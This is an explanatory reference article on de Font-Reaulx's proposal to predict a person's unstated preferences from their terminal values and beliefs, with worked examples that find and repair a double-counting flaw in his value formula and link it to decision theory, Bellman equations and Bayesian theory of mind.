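# Terminal and instrumental values as a basis for predicting human preferences

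## Predicting what a person would want from what the person already wants

People want many things only for the sake of other things. Someone who wants a bus pass usually wants it to get to work, and wants to get to work for the pay, the company, or sometimes the work itself. Philosophers have long divided wants into means and ends in this way. If an artificial agent knew a person's ends and how the person believes they can be achieved, it might be able to predict what that person would want in situations where they have never made a choice or stated a preference.

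In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that we can predict what a person would want from what the person already wants. For example, he does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin and has never seen the cousin around scorpions, but he is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have one in the bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin cares about health and bodily integrity, which a scorpion threatens. He thinks a machine could reason the same way about arbitrary outcomes. This is a broad claim about how human wants are related, and parts of it could be false.

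De Font-Reaulx first proposed the idea in 2023 as an entry to a research contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* had called for work on trained agents that keep their abilities in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. The entry won a prize, which Akash (2023) announced that July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Later that year he presented the paper at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and in May 2025 he posted it as a preprint.

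### Ends, means and beliefs

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, such as "I have the flu" or "the clinic closes". Formally, de Font-Reaulx treats an outcome as a set of possible worlds, so "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" stands for every complete way the world could be in which the tower is there. A *preference* is a particular person's ranking of one outcome above another. It depends on how the person would judge an outcome on encountering it, so the cousin can have a preference about scorpions in the bedroom without ever having thought about the possibility.

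A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake (philosophers also say "intrinsic" or "final" value). An *instrumental value* is something a person values because they expect it to bring about something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives an example. You want chocolate, and the supermarket has some. You can drive there if you get into the car, and you can get into the car if you have the keys, so you put the keys in your pocket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. You no longer have a reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, so you take the keys out of your pocket. You still want chocolate as much as before, so you order a chocolate pizza. In a *means-end chain* like this one, each step is valuable only because it leads to the next, so a single piece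 of news about the end of the chain can make all the steps worthless.

The links are beliefs. A person's *world model* is all of his or her beliefs about what causes what, and how probably. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would want to keep it away from her, though he would still want to save her life just as much. Anyone predicting what he will ask the doctor for therefore needs to know his beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than the medical facts. De Font-Reaulx asks, without settling the question, whether a machine should help someone smoke if that person values smoking only because of a false belief that it is nearly harmless. That is a moral question, and predicting that the person will want a cigarette does not require answering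 it.

David Hume thought a chain of wants must end somewhere, because one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another forever. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume adds that the man might also say he needs health for his work, which he does for money, which is "the instrument of pleasure". The same means can serve several ends, so a person's wants look more like a branching network than a set of separate chains.

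Hume's argument shows that the chains end, but not that they end in the same few places for everybody or that people can correctly report where their own chains end. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about such reports. English uses the same word, "want", for the end of saving a sister and the means of injecting her with penicillin. He also doubts that people store the history of how they came to value things, so they have to reconstruct it, and they make mistakes.

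### What a person never gets to show

Much research on teaching machines what people value starts from behaviour. The best-known approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function is the score the agent attaches to each immediate state or step. Inferring it is hard because many different wants could explain the same choice. De Font-Reaulx assumes for the sake of argument that a machine has overcome this difficulty, and asks what it would still lack.

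A machine could correctly learn what a man named Ben thinks about tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise. Ben would still have attitudes he has never revealed, some about ordinary things that never came up and others about things that have never happened, such as the use of a new technology or a new kind of disaster. The machine could be right about every value Ben has communicated and wrong about all the others, because the values he has communicated don't by themselves determine the rest. De Font-Reaulx uses the term *value generalization problem* for the problem of predicting a person's values over outcomes for which the person has given no evidence.

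How much the problem matters depends on what the machine can do. Software that only picks the next song needs to know Ben's taste in music. Software that could also move his savings or answer his doctor would need to know much more about his values, but Ben would have no more time to explain them. The machine must therefore guess a larger share of his values as the range of outcomes it can affect grows. De Font-Reaulx has in mind the extreme case of machines more capable than people, which could cause unprecedented catastrophes.

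Current systems do not reliably infer the value behind a person's choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, describe a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatment options and who all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient cares about understanding and deciding, or that the patient likes family doctors. The researchers showed nine language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that served justice and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the pairing and asked the models which option the user would pick. On average, the models chose the option that matched the user's value 30% of the time. Every model scored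 below the 50% expected by chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still scored below chance.

The value and the style predicted the earlier choices equally well, so a prediction based on style was consistent with the evidence. A model that relied on style lacked, or failed to use, the background assumption that people usually care more about harm than about tone. The "deep values" in this benchmark are things people want to want on reflection, which differs from wanting something for its own sake. The experiment shows that a set of widely used models from 2025 did not make the generalization by default. It does not test de Font-Reaulx's method, because it did not give the models a person's ends and beliefs to reason from.

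An obvious alternative is to use data about other people. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard by combining the listener's history with the habits of millions of others. De Font-Reaulx grants that this works for music but doubts that it works in general. Many situations are too personal. High earners may prefer opera to country music more often than other people do, but nobody can use that kind of correlation to predict whether a particular woman wants her brother to move back in with her. Statistical methods also need a lot of data, which are scarcest in such cases, and there are no past reactions to an outcome that has never occurred.

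The objection that there are no precedents applies most strongly to a method that looks up how people reacted to the same thing before. A statistical model that describes outcomes by their features can help predict reactions to a new outcome if the features that mattered in the old cases still matter in the new one. This is hard to know in advance, and hardest for the strange outcomes that worry de Font-Reaulx most.

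### Are human values too messy to predict?

De Font-Reaulx argues against a view he finds widespread in AI safety research, that human values are too many and too varied for this kind of prediction. The view persists in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), which lists the complexity and diversity of human values among the things that complicate alignment. He acknowledges that people value things as different as fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger, a proof of Fermat's last theorem and a steady supply of HBO series. Prediction would be relatively easy if people valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain, but no such rule seems to cover the list.

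His source for the messy view is again Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that a human brain implements "a thousand shards of desire". On Yudkowsky's account, a mother's love for her daughter is one of these shards. It does not result from calculating what the love will lead to, and the other shards do not derive from it. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the same idea, explains what this would mean for prediction. Reasoning about facts has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", which is why creatures that evolved to find fruit trees could go on to explain the motions of the planets. Value has no such core, according to the article, so a machine that does well on problems A, B and C may fail on D.

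The article describes a hypothetical attempt to teach a machine what "worthwhile happiness" is. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. Once corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after further correction, a person living in a simulation. Then somebody has to explain that relationships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

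De Font-Reaulx replies that the claim of irreducible complexity "is false". That overstates what he has shown, because most of his argument is compatible with the view he rejects. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki page from the community in which the messy view took shape, says that a few ends can explain many human choices, since the desire to survive alone produces innumerable actions and subgoals. But it denies that the ends reduce to one another. In support, it gives the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people have held to be good in themselves, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* also reproduces the list. Somebody could have thirty ends like these, none reducible to another, and thirty thousand wants that all derive from them, including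 the aversion to scorpions. Yudkowsky himself described both the means-end structure and the thousand shards within a single year, apparently seeing no conflict between them.

De Font-Reaulx and the defenders of complexity still disagree about how many ends a person has, how much evidence an observer needs to learn each one, and how often a new outcome affects an end the observer has missed. Neither side offers figures.

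The reference article contains a second objection, and it seems to me the more troubling one for the proposal.

 

People often explain one thing they value as a means to another, for example by saying that freedom is good because it makes people happy. This explanation fits everyday cases, where a little more freedom often makes someone a little happier. But a person who cared only about happiness would give up freedom entirely for a more effective route to happiness, and in the extreme would choose a world of brains set to maximum bliss. Someone who recoils from that world values freedom for more than its effects on happiness. An observer who treated freedom only as a means to happiness could predict that person's preferences correctly for years, then fail badly on the first outcome that increased one and reduced the other. De Font-Reaulx wants his method above all for unfamiliar outcomes,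 where this kind of error would show up.

### The argument in premises

With the ground cleared, the proposal comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A person values some outcomes for their own sake. (If Hume is right that reasons must stop somewhere, this is partly a point of logic. Which outcomes they are is an empirical question.)
2. A person values most other outcomes because he or she expects them to promote or protect those ends. (Empirical.)
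3. The person's own world model supplies the connection, so that wants change when the relevant beliefs change. (Empirical.)
4. An observer can learn enough of the person's ends and beliefs from limited evidence. (Empirical.)
5. Given the ends and the beliefs, one can calculate how much the person would value a further outcome. (Mathematical, once the earlier premises are in place.)
6. Therefore an observer can predict the person's preferences among outcomes for which the person has given no evidence.

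De Font-Reaulx illustrates this reasoning with a woman named Miriam. If you know that Miriam does not want the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, you can infer that she will value being vaccinated and will probably get the shot. Conversely, if you see her get the shot, you can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. You can then predict that she will value other ways of avoiding the flu, such as keeping her distance from a coughing colleague, even if she has never shown you anything about them. Inferring her goal from her behaviour relies on *Bayesian theory of mind*, a family of models that infer beliefs and wants from behaviour by finding which of them would make the behaviour probable. De Font-Reaulx extends this method to infer one value from another.

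He attributes the neglect of this possibility to the way preferences are usually represented. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that several of the main alignment methods assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. A *utility function* represents a preference ranking as a set of numbers, without the reasons for the ranking. It can record that Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and being free of flu to having it, but not that she wants the first because of the second. Without that fact, one preference can't be inferred from the other. Yudkowsky had noticed the same gap in 2007. In the simplest model of a decision, actions lead directly to final outcomes, so instrumental values disappear. They reappear only when the model includes the network of causes.

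De Font-Reaulx says that cognitive neuroscience gives "overwhelming" support to the claims that people want means for the sake of ends and that beliefs connect the two. Many studies in that field explain motivation by computations of expected value. These studies are good evidence that people often weigh what they expect to follow from a choice, but they don't show that most wants arise this way, since a person may also act from habit or loyalty, or because of a promise.

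The argument depends most on premise 4, that an observer can learn enough about a particular person, yet this premise has the least support. De Font-Reaulx's main evidence is that people already manage it, even with strangers. But he knew nothing about Macron's cousin, the stranger in his example, and drew on his knowledge of people in general for both the cousin's ends and the belief that scorpions sting. The example shows that prediction is easy where nearly everyone shares both the end and the belief. It doesn't support the premise in the personal cases, which were his first reason for thinking that population statistics would fail. In his contest entry, he conceded that the idea rests on empirical claims that could easily turn out false, including how accurately people predict each other's values.

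The calculation in premise 5 has to start from the person's ends each time. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to be inside the car but, as Yudkowsky remarks, would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in. "Wants to be in the car" is a summary that works for the usual ways of getting in. To predict whether the person would want to use an unusual way, an observer has to consider how it would affect everything else the person cares about. De Font-Reaulx's formula therefore adds an outcome's value in itself to the difference the person expects it to make to other valued outcomes.

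## Computing an outcome's value from what it leads to

De Font-Reaulx sets out the formula in an appendix. It gives V(o), the total value of an outcome o to a particular person:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the outcome's terminal worth, or how much the person values o for its own sake. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ are the ones that o would affect, according to the person's world model. For each of them, Impact compares what the person can expect if o happens with what the person can expect if it doesn't:

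Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is the probability of x given o, as the person sees it. Because x either happens or doesn't, the expression shortens to:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

In words, the impact of o through x is how much x matters, multiplied by how much o changes the chance of x.

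De Font-Reaulx gives no numbers, so the figures below and the checks that use them are this reference's own. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having the flu and 0 to not having it. She believes her risk this winter is 4% if she gets vaccinated and 10% if she doesn't. Her expected value is −4 with the shot (4% of −100) and −10 without it, so vaccination is worth +6 to her. It is worth 0 to someone who is already immune, because their chance of flu is the same either way.

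The points only show how much of one thing Miriam would trade for another. If the shot also gives her a sore arm, which she values at −1, then r(o) is −1 and the total value of the shot falls to +5. Her brother shares her beliefs but minds the flu only a tenth as much. He gains 0.6 from the protection and loses 1 to the sore arm, so he skips the shot. Williams (2022) describes a similar conflict in *Aptness and means-end coherence*. Williams dislikes a massage because it hurts, but pays for it because it helps his posture and health. Someone who knew only that both siblings dislike flu and sore arms could not predict that they would choose differently.

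### Following the chain further back

Suppose Miriam's local pharmacy might close. She has never thought about this, but her beliefs about distances and about her own laziness imply an 80% chance that she gets the flu shot if the pharmacy stays open and a 30% chance if it closes. With the pharmacy open, her flu risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.2%. With it closed, the risk is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.2%. The closure adds three percentage points to her risk of catching the flu, which is worth −100 to her, so the closure is worth −3 if it affects nothing else she cares about. An observer can predict that she would prefer the pharmacy to stay open and would accept trouble worth as much as −3 to her to save it.

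That calculation linked the closure directly to the flu. The formula should give the same answer when applied through vaccination, the step in between, but it gives double the true figure. Vaccination is worth +6. Not getting vaccinated is also an outcome, and the same rule values it at −6 because it raises the flu risk by six points. The impact of the closure through vaccination is then [6 − (−6)] × (0.3 − 0.8) = −6.

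The error arises because +6 and −6 both express the same difference between getting the shot and not getting it. Miriam expects −4 with the shot and −10 without it, a difference of 6 points, but the formula subtracts −6 from +6 and gets 12. The problem doesn't appear in De Font-Reaulx's own example because that example has only one link, from vaccination to flu. The −100 for flu is a terminal worth, so it doesn't already include a comparison with the alternative.

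Each further link doubles the error. Suppose a rumour that the pharmacist will retire raises the chance of closure from 10% to 60%. Miriam's flu risk rises from 5.5% to 7%, so the retirement is worth −1.5, but the formula returns −6. The error also doubles if an observer describes the same chain in more detail. Suppose people get the shot if and only if they sit down in the pharmacist's chair. Adding "sits down in the chair" as a separate step changes the computed value of the closure from −6 to −12, even though nothing in Miriam's life has changed.

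Decision theorists try to avoid this kind of dependence on description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that an act's expected utility should be the same however one divides the possible states of the world. Otherwise, an act could be the best choice under one accurate description of a problem but not under another.

The formula still gets the sign right in these examples, so the doubling doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to know whether Miriam would welcome the closure. But the doubling can make the formula's predictions wrong when she has to choose between outcomes. Suppose she can have either a guarantee that the pharmacy stays open, which is worth 3 to her, or a free lunch, which she values at 4 for its own sake. She will take the lunch, but the formula scores the guarantee at 6 and predicts that she will choose it instead.

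One could avoid the doubling by giving "not vaccinated" a value of 0 whenever it appears inside another calculation. The closure then gets the correct value, −3. But the observer would need a second number, −6, to say how much Miriam minds missing the shot. V would then no longer fit de Font-Reaulx's definition of it as a single function that assigns one value to each outcome.

The formula can also overcount because it adds up the impacts on all the outcomes that o "causally bears on", and the closure bears on both vaccination and flu. Even with "not vaccinated" set to 0, the closure scores −3 through vaccination and another −3 through flu, although Miriam faces only one extra risk of one illness. Counting only the closure's direct effects would solve this, since it affects her flu risk only through vaccination, but the same fix would not work in every case. For example, a single clinic visit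 might give Miriam both the shot and a nasal spray, neither of which she would get otherwise. If either would cut her risk from 10% to 4%, and the two together work no better than one, each is worth +6 on its own. Both are direct effects of the visit, so the formula gives the visit +12 when it is worth only +6.

### Counting only the ends

These errors disappear if the observer attaches worth only to the things Miriam values for their own sake and makes the subtraction once, at the end:

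V(o) = expected total terminal worth if o happens − expected total terminal worth if o does not happen

For the pharmacy, this is −8.2 − (−5.2), or −3. For the pharmacist's retirement, it is −7 − (−5.5), or −1.5. For the clinic visit, it is −4 − (−10), or +6. Vaccination still affects the calculation because it determines how the closure changes the chance of flu, but it adds no value of its own. The separate term r(o) is also no longer needed. If Miriam minds the sore arm, it goes on the list of ends and counts only where the shot takes place.

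The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula of this kind for choosing between acts. It multiplies the worth of each "basic intrinsic desire" by the probability that the act would fulfil it, and adds the results. In its example, a person wants only health, worth 4, and wisdom, worth 8, and an act makes each of the four combinations of having or lacking them equally likely. Averaging over the combinations gives (12 + 4 + 8 + 0) / 4, or 6. The formula also gives 6, as half of 4 plus half of 8, and is much shorter to calculate when there are many desires. To find how much the act matters to the person, one must still subtract what the person could expect without it.

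The list of ends has to be complete. A person may dislike gambling as such, and prefer a certain loss of 5 to an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, even though the expected value is the same. The encyclopedia includes the risk itself among the outcomes of a risky act. So an observer has to find out whether Miriam minds being at risk, as well as whether she minds being ill.

Williams argues that wants ought to fit together in roughly this way. He starts with how good each complete way the world could be is, judged by the person's own standards. An outcome's "actual value" is then the value of the world that would result if the outcome came about. The person doesn't know which world that is, so they can't match each want to the outcome's actual value. Williams measures how far a whole set of wants is from the actual values by squaring the gap for each outcome and adding up the squares. He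 proves that if no assignment of probabilities makes the wants equal to expected actual values, then some other set of wants is closer to the actual values whatever the world turns out to be like. The result depends on squared distance, or something close to it, being the right measure, which he discusses at length. It also concerns what would make wants rational, so Miriam's wants could fail the test, and an observer who assumed that they passed would then predict her badly.

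Even the repaired formula has to be applied carefully when predicting which of two outcomes a person prefers. Suppose Miriam has an appointment for a flu shot and is 99% sure to get it. A coughing colleague is certain to come to the office, and keeping him at home would take two points off her flu risk whether or not she gets the shot. Compared with not happening, vaccination is worth +6 and the colleague's staying at home is worth +2. But if a friend could arrange just one of these for her, she would ask for the colleague to stay at home, because she will almost certainly get the shot anyway. Her expected value is about −2 if the friend keeps the colleague away and −4 if the friend secures the shot. If she instead had to choose between getting the shot with the colleague present and having him stay at home but getting no shot, she would choose the shot, at −4 against −8. To predict the choice,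 the observer has to compare what Miriam expects under each option, including what would happen to the rest of her plans.

### Causes and signs

So far P(x | o) has been an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of x among the cases where o holds. That is a mistake when o is a sign of x rather than a cause of it, as with a medical test. Suppose Miriam has a 10% chance of already having the flu and takes a test that comes back clean 90% of the time. Her chance of having the flu is 2% after a clean result and 82% after any other result. The formula then gives a clean result a value of +80. An observer using it would predict that Miriam cares far more about getting a clean result than about getting the shot, and might expect her to have a healthy neighbour supply the swab, which would produce a clean result without changing her chance of being ill.

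The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes efficacy, which is causing an outcome, from auspiciousness, which is being evidence for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. The book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a hypothetical gene for bad decisions, carried by half of the people with some interest in the theory of rational choice and by nobody without any. Reading the book is therefore evidence of having the gene, but a reader who has it would not get rid of it by closing the book.

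De Font-Reaulx knows about the problem and presents his formula with conditional probabilities only as a simple version. His first correction uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do operator*, which applies to a world model drawn as a network with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Learning that the test is clean changes the probabilities of the result's causes as well as its effects, so Miriam concludes that she is probably well. Writing do(clean) means supposing that something outside the network sets the result to clean, so its causes keep their earlier probabilities and only its effects can change. Her chance of having the flu is 10% under both do(clean) and do(not clean), so the impact of the clean result through flu is 0. Vaccination does causally affect her risk of flu, so do(vaccinated) still lowers it from 10% to 4%.

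The same applies to the pharmacy, which may close during a flu outbreak because its staff are ill. If Miriam's flu risk were 20% in weeks when the pharmacy is closed and 5% in weeks when it is open, the closure's value computed from these conditional probabilities would be −15. But the outbreak accounts for most of that difference, and the closure itself is still worth −3. A program that estimated her world model from correlations alone would greatly overstate how much she would give to keep the pharmacy open.

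De Font-Reaulx's other correction replaces the probability of x given do(o) with the probability that x would happen if o did. This follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that such a conditional is true if x holds in the nearest possible world where o does. The change seems to add little in Miriam's case once the do operator is in place, and it raises a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If nobody flips a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" need not add up to one. There may likewise be no fact about whether Miriam would catch the flu after getting the shot, only a 4% chance of it. Several later versions of causal decision theory avoid this difficulty by not using these conditionals.

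The causal version also has a drawback. Miriam opens the envelope with her test result, hoping very much that it is clean. She would be delighted to encounter a clean result, which means that she values it on de Font-Reaulx's definition. Yet his corrected formula gives that result a value of 0 unless it has effects, such as letting her go to work. The formula is a better measure of what she would try to bring about than of what she would be glad to learn.

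The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory that does measure how welcome a piece of news would be. In his theory the desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how probable each is given A:

Desirability(A) = P(S₁ | A) × Desirability(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × Desirability(A and Sₙ)

where exactly one of S₁ to Sₙ is true. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, suggests picturing A as a region on a map of possibilities. Its desirability is then the average over the smaller areas inside it. For the test, Miriam expects −10 before she opens the envelope, −2 if the result is clean and −82 if it isn't. Jeffrey conventionally sets the zero point at what the person expects before learning anything new, so the clean result is worth +8 to her and the other result −72. That seems a fair picture of her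 mood at the door.

Jeffrey's scale also affects prediction because it measures the value of news against what a person already expects. If Miriam thinks she has an 80% chance of getting the shot, she expects −5.2 overall, so learning that she will get it is worth +1.2 and learning that she won't is worth −4.8. The gap is still 6. At 99%, the good news is worth only +0.06 and the bad news −5.94. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that desirability has to behave like this, using the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. Learning that they will survive is hardly news, while learning that they won't would be devastating. Jeffrey even claimed that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true".

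Miriam may still care a great deal about a shot that she is sure of getting. An observer who mistook her lack of excitement for indifference would badly mispredict her reaction if the appointment fell through. The subtraction in de Font-Reaulx's formula avoids that error because it always compares an outcome with its absence, however unlikely the absence is. De Font-Reaulx correctly notes that Jeffrey's theory, in a form developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, can represent the diagram of Miriam's values, but the resulting numbers measure something different from what his corrected formula measures.

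### The Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning, programs learn to act by collecting rewards, and many of them rely on the *Bellman equation* to score their situation. When there are no further choices to make, it says that the value of a state is the reward received there plus the expected value of the next state:

Value(s) = reward(s) + γ × [P(s₁ | s) × Value(s₁) + … + P(sₙ | s) × Value(sₙ)]

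The factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but here it is set to 1. A program calculates the values by working backwards from the final outcomes. Having the flu is worth −100, which makes getting the shot worth −4 and not getting it worth −10. A closed pharmacy is then worth 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × (−10) = −8.2. An open one is worth −5.2.

De Font-Reaulx notes that his formula closely resembles the Bellman equation. He says the main difference is that the Bellman equation counts everything that follows a state, while his formula subtracts whatever the outcome is not responsible for. Suppose Miriam's neighbour has just recovered from the flu, so his risk is 4% with or without the shot. Being vaccinated has a Bellman value of −4 for both of them, because they face the same risk afterwards. But the shot makes a difference of 6 to Miriam and none to the neighbour, so only Miriam would go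 out of her way to get it.

He is right that the difference matters here. The Bellman equation passes expected totals back along the chain, and these combine correctly however many links there are. De Font-Reaulx's formula also works backward, but it passes back differences, which already include a comparison with the alternative, and then compares them again, which causes the doubling. An observer can find the difference without doubling it by using the Bellman equation all the way back to the pharmacy and only then subtracting −5.2 from −8.2. In a network where one event has several causes, or where symptoms can be mistaken for causes, the states need to record all the relevant facts and the probabilities have to be causal.

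An observer can check a person's stated values against the equation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried this on language models with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two possible endings, and a fixed chance of reaching each ending from each start. In one, the first starting state led to the good ending 70% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. The researchers looked for rewards on the endings that would reproduce the values a model had given to all four states. They report a closer fit in more capable models. The test is fairly lenient because the researchers chose the rewards to fit, so only the values of the two starting states could fail to match. It also didn't include people, but an observer could put similar questions to Miriam before relying on the equation to predict her preferences.

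### Things that matter only together

Every calculation so far has assumed that terminal values add up, which they often do. *Separability*, another textbook chapter, describes someone who values being rich at 2 and being famous at 1. Being both is then worth 3, and an observer who learned the two numbers separately could predict how the person would rank all four combinations.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thinks this awareness has great value, although the object has little or none if nobody is aware of it, and simply being aware of something is often worth very little. The whole is therefore worth much more than the sum of its parts. Moore called such a whole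 "organic", and philosophers now speak of *organic unities*. He was writing about what is good rather than what people want, but people can also want a whole much more than the sum of how much they want its parts.

Suppose Miriam's daughter plays the cello. If her daughter plays at a concert Miriam can't attend, that is worth 1 to Miriam. Attending a concert is worth 0 to her if her daughter isn't playing. Attending while her daughter plays is worth 10, which is 9 more than the sum of the separate values. An observer who had seen Miriam at every school concert might attribute those 9 points to a love of concerts, and would then wrongly expect her to attend one when her daughter is at home with a cold.

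Moore distinguishes a part of a valuable whole from a means to it. Both are necessary for the good, and neither need have any value by itself. But if the laws of nature were different, the same good could exist without the means, though never without the part. For Miriam, the hall is mainly a means. If a live broadcast let her hear her daughter just as well, she might happily stay at home. Her daughter's playing is part of what she wants. This distinction affects how an observer should draw the network. An arrow from the hall to the pleasure of hearing her daughter represents a belief about cause and effect, which new information could change. The link between her daughter's playing and hearing her daughter play is fixed because it follows from what the words mean.

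The obvious fix is to put "Miriam hears her daughter play" on the list of ends, with a worth of 9, so that the worths add up again. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?* (2022), defends this as a general policy, because he thinks a failure of addition shows that the list of ends was incomplete. For example, he likes cycling and he likes music, but he doesn't like listening to music while cycling. He explains that he also cares about concentrating on what he is doing, and the combination spoils that. Similarly, in a case he attributes to Kant, he says that if happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, that is because it also matters whether people get what they deserve.

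Schwarz acknowledges that this policy is hard to refute because he treats additivity as a constraint on how to think about value rather than a substantive hypothesis. If all else fails, he allows, one can treat each complete combination of everything that matters as a single end. But ten things that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and an observer who had to learn a separate value for each would lose the predictive advantage of knowing a person's ends. The method works only if combinations like the one at the concert are few enough to learn, and neither Moore's argument nor Schwarz's shows how common they are among the things people want.

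According to Schwarz, addition requires *separability*, meaning that replacing one component with another always makes things better or always makes them worse, whatever the other components are. Given some technical conditions, separable values can be put on a scale where they add up. A commenter on his post questions one of these conditions, that adjusting a single component can always produce any value between two others. Someone who thought that the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of the undeserving would have a gap in the scale that no adjustment could fill. Schwarz agrees that the condition could fail but suspects that this isn't a serious obstacle.

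Organic unities also make it harder to ask people about their ends. Moore thought that a thing has the same intrinsic value in any whole, and that we can find this value by imagining the thing in isolation. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a part's value can change with its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* notes that Moore's test would be unreliable if Dancy were right. Even if Moore is right, the test gives only the value of the parts. If someone asked Miriam to value her daughter's playing and an evening in the hall separately, she could truthfully answer 1 and 0, and the questioner would not learn about the other 9, which comes from combining them.

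## Working back from choices to the ends behind them

The calculations so far began with Miriam's ends and beliefs and worked out what else she would want. An observer usually has to begin with something a person did. Using Bayesian theory of mind, the observer reverses the calculation and asks which wants and beliefs would have made that act probable.

De Font-Reaulx takes the method from a model that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2009. He illustrates it with Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies in a shop. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. The rule for choosing between such explanations is:

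P(want and belief | act) ∝ P(act | want and belief) × P(want and belief)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each explanation, the observer multiplies the two terms on the right, then divides the product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of the shoppers at this shelf want anchovies and 70% want tuna. Someone who wants anchovies picks up this can 90% of the time, and someone who wants tuna picks it up by mistake 5% of the time. Multiplying each group's share by its rate gives 0.27 for anchovies and 0.035 for tuna, so the chance that a stranger holding the can wants anchovies is 0.27 / 0.305, or about 89%. But suppose the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, and so starts with a 1% chance that he wants them. The products are then 0.009 and 0.0495, which makes the chance that he picked up the can by mistake about 85%. The observer can predict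 that he will put it back once he reads the label.

### From the flu shot to the reason for it

De Font-Reaulx considered only one end behind Miriam's flu shot, avoiding the flu, but people get flu shots for other reasons too. Suppose Ruth has a frail father in a care home and an employer that pays a bonus to vaccinated staff. An observer sees her get the shot and later stay away from her father while she has a cough. The table gives the observer's starting probabilities for three possible ends, the chance of each act given each end, and the results.

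| Possible end | At the start | Chance of getting the shot | After the shot | Chance of staying away | After both acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own health | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Her father's health | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| The bonus | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

After the shot, the products are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.09, which total 0.60. Dividing each product by this total gives the fourth column. The shot is weak evidence because people with any of these ends would quite often get one. Staying away is much stronger evidence because it is common among people who want to protect a parent and uncommon among the others. The second set of products is 0.10, 0.315 and 0.03, which total 0.445.

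The care home now proposes to ban visits during a flu outbreak, and Ruth has never expressed a view on such bans. If her father's health is her end, her view depends on how she thinks flu gets into the home. Suppose she assigns −100 to his catching flu and −5 to a month without visits. If she thinks the ban would cut his risk from 20% to 8%, it is worth 12 − 5 = +7 to her. If she thinks staff bring in most of the flu, so the ban would cut his risk only to 17%, it is worth 3 − 5 = −2.

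The observer doesn't know which of these she believes, and neither act revealed it. Suppose that 80% of people who want to protect a parent would favour the ban, as would 30% of everyone else. Given a 71% chance that Ruth wants to protect a parent, the chance that she favours the ban is 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 65%. Before either act it was 45%, and the shot alone raised it only to 47.5%. The method can therefore help predict Ruth's view of an outcome on which she has never acted or spoken, but the improvement is modest, and most of it comes from a single act that happened to distinguish between her possible ends.

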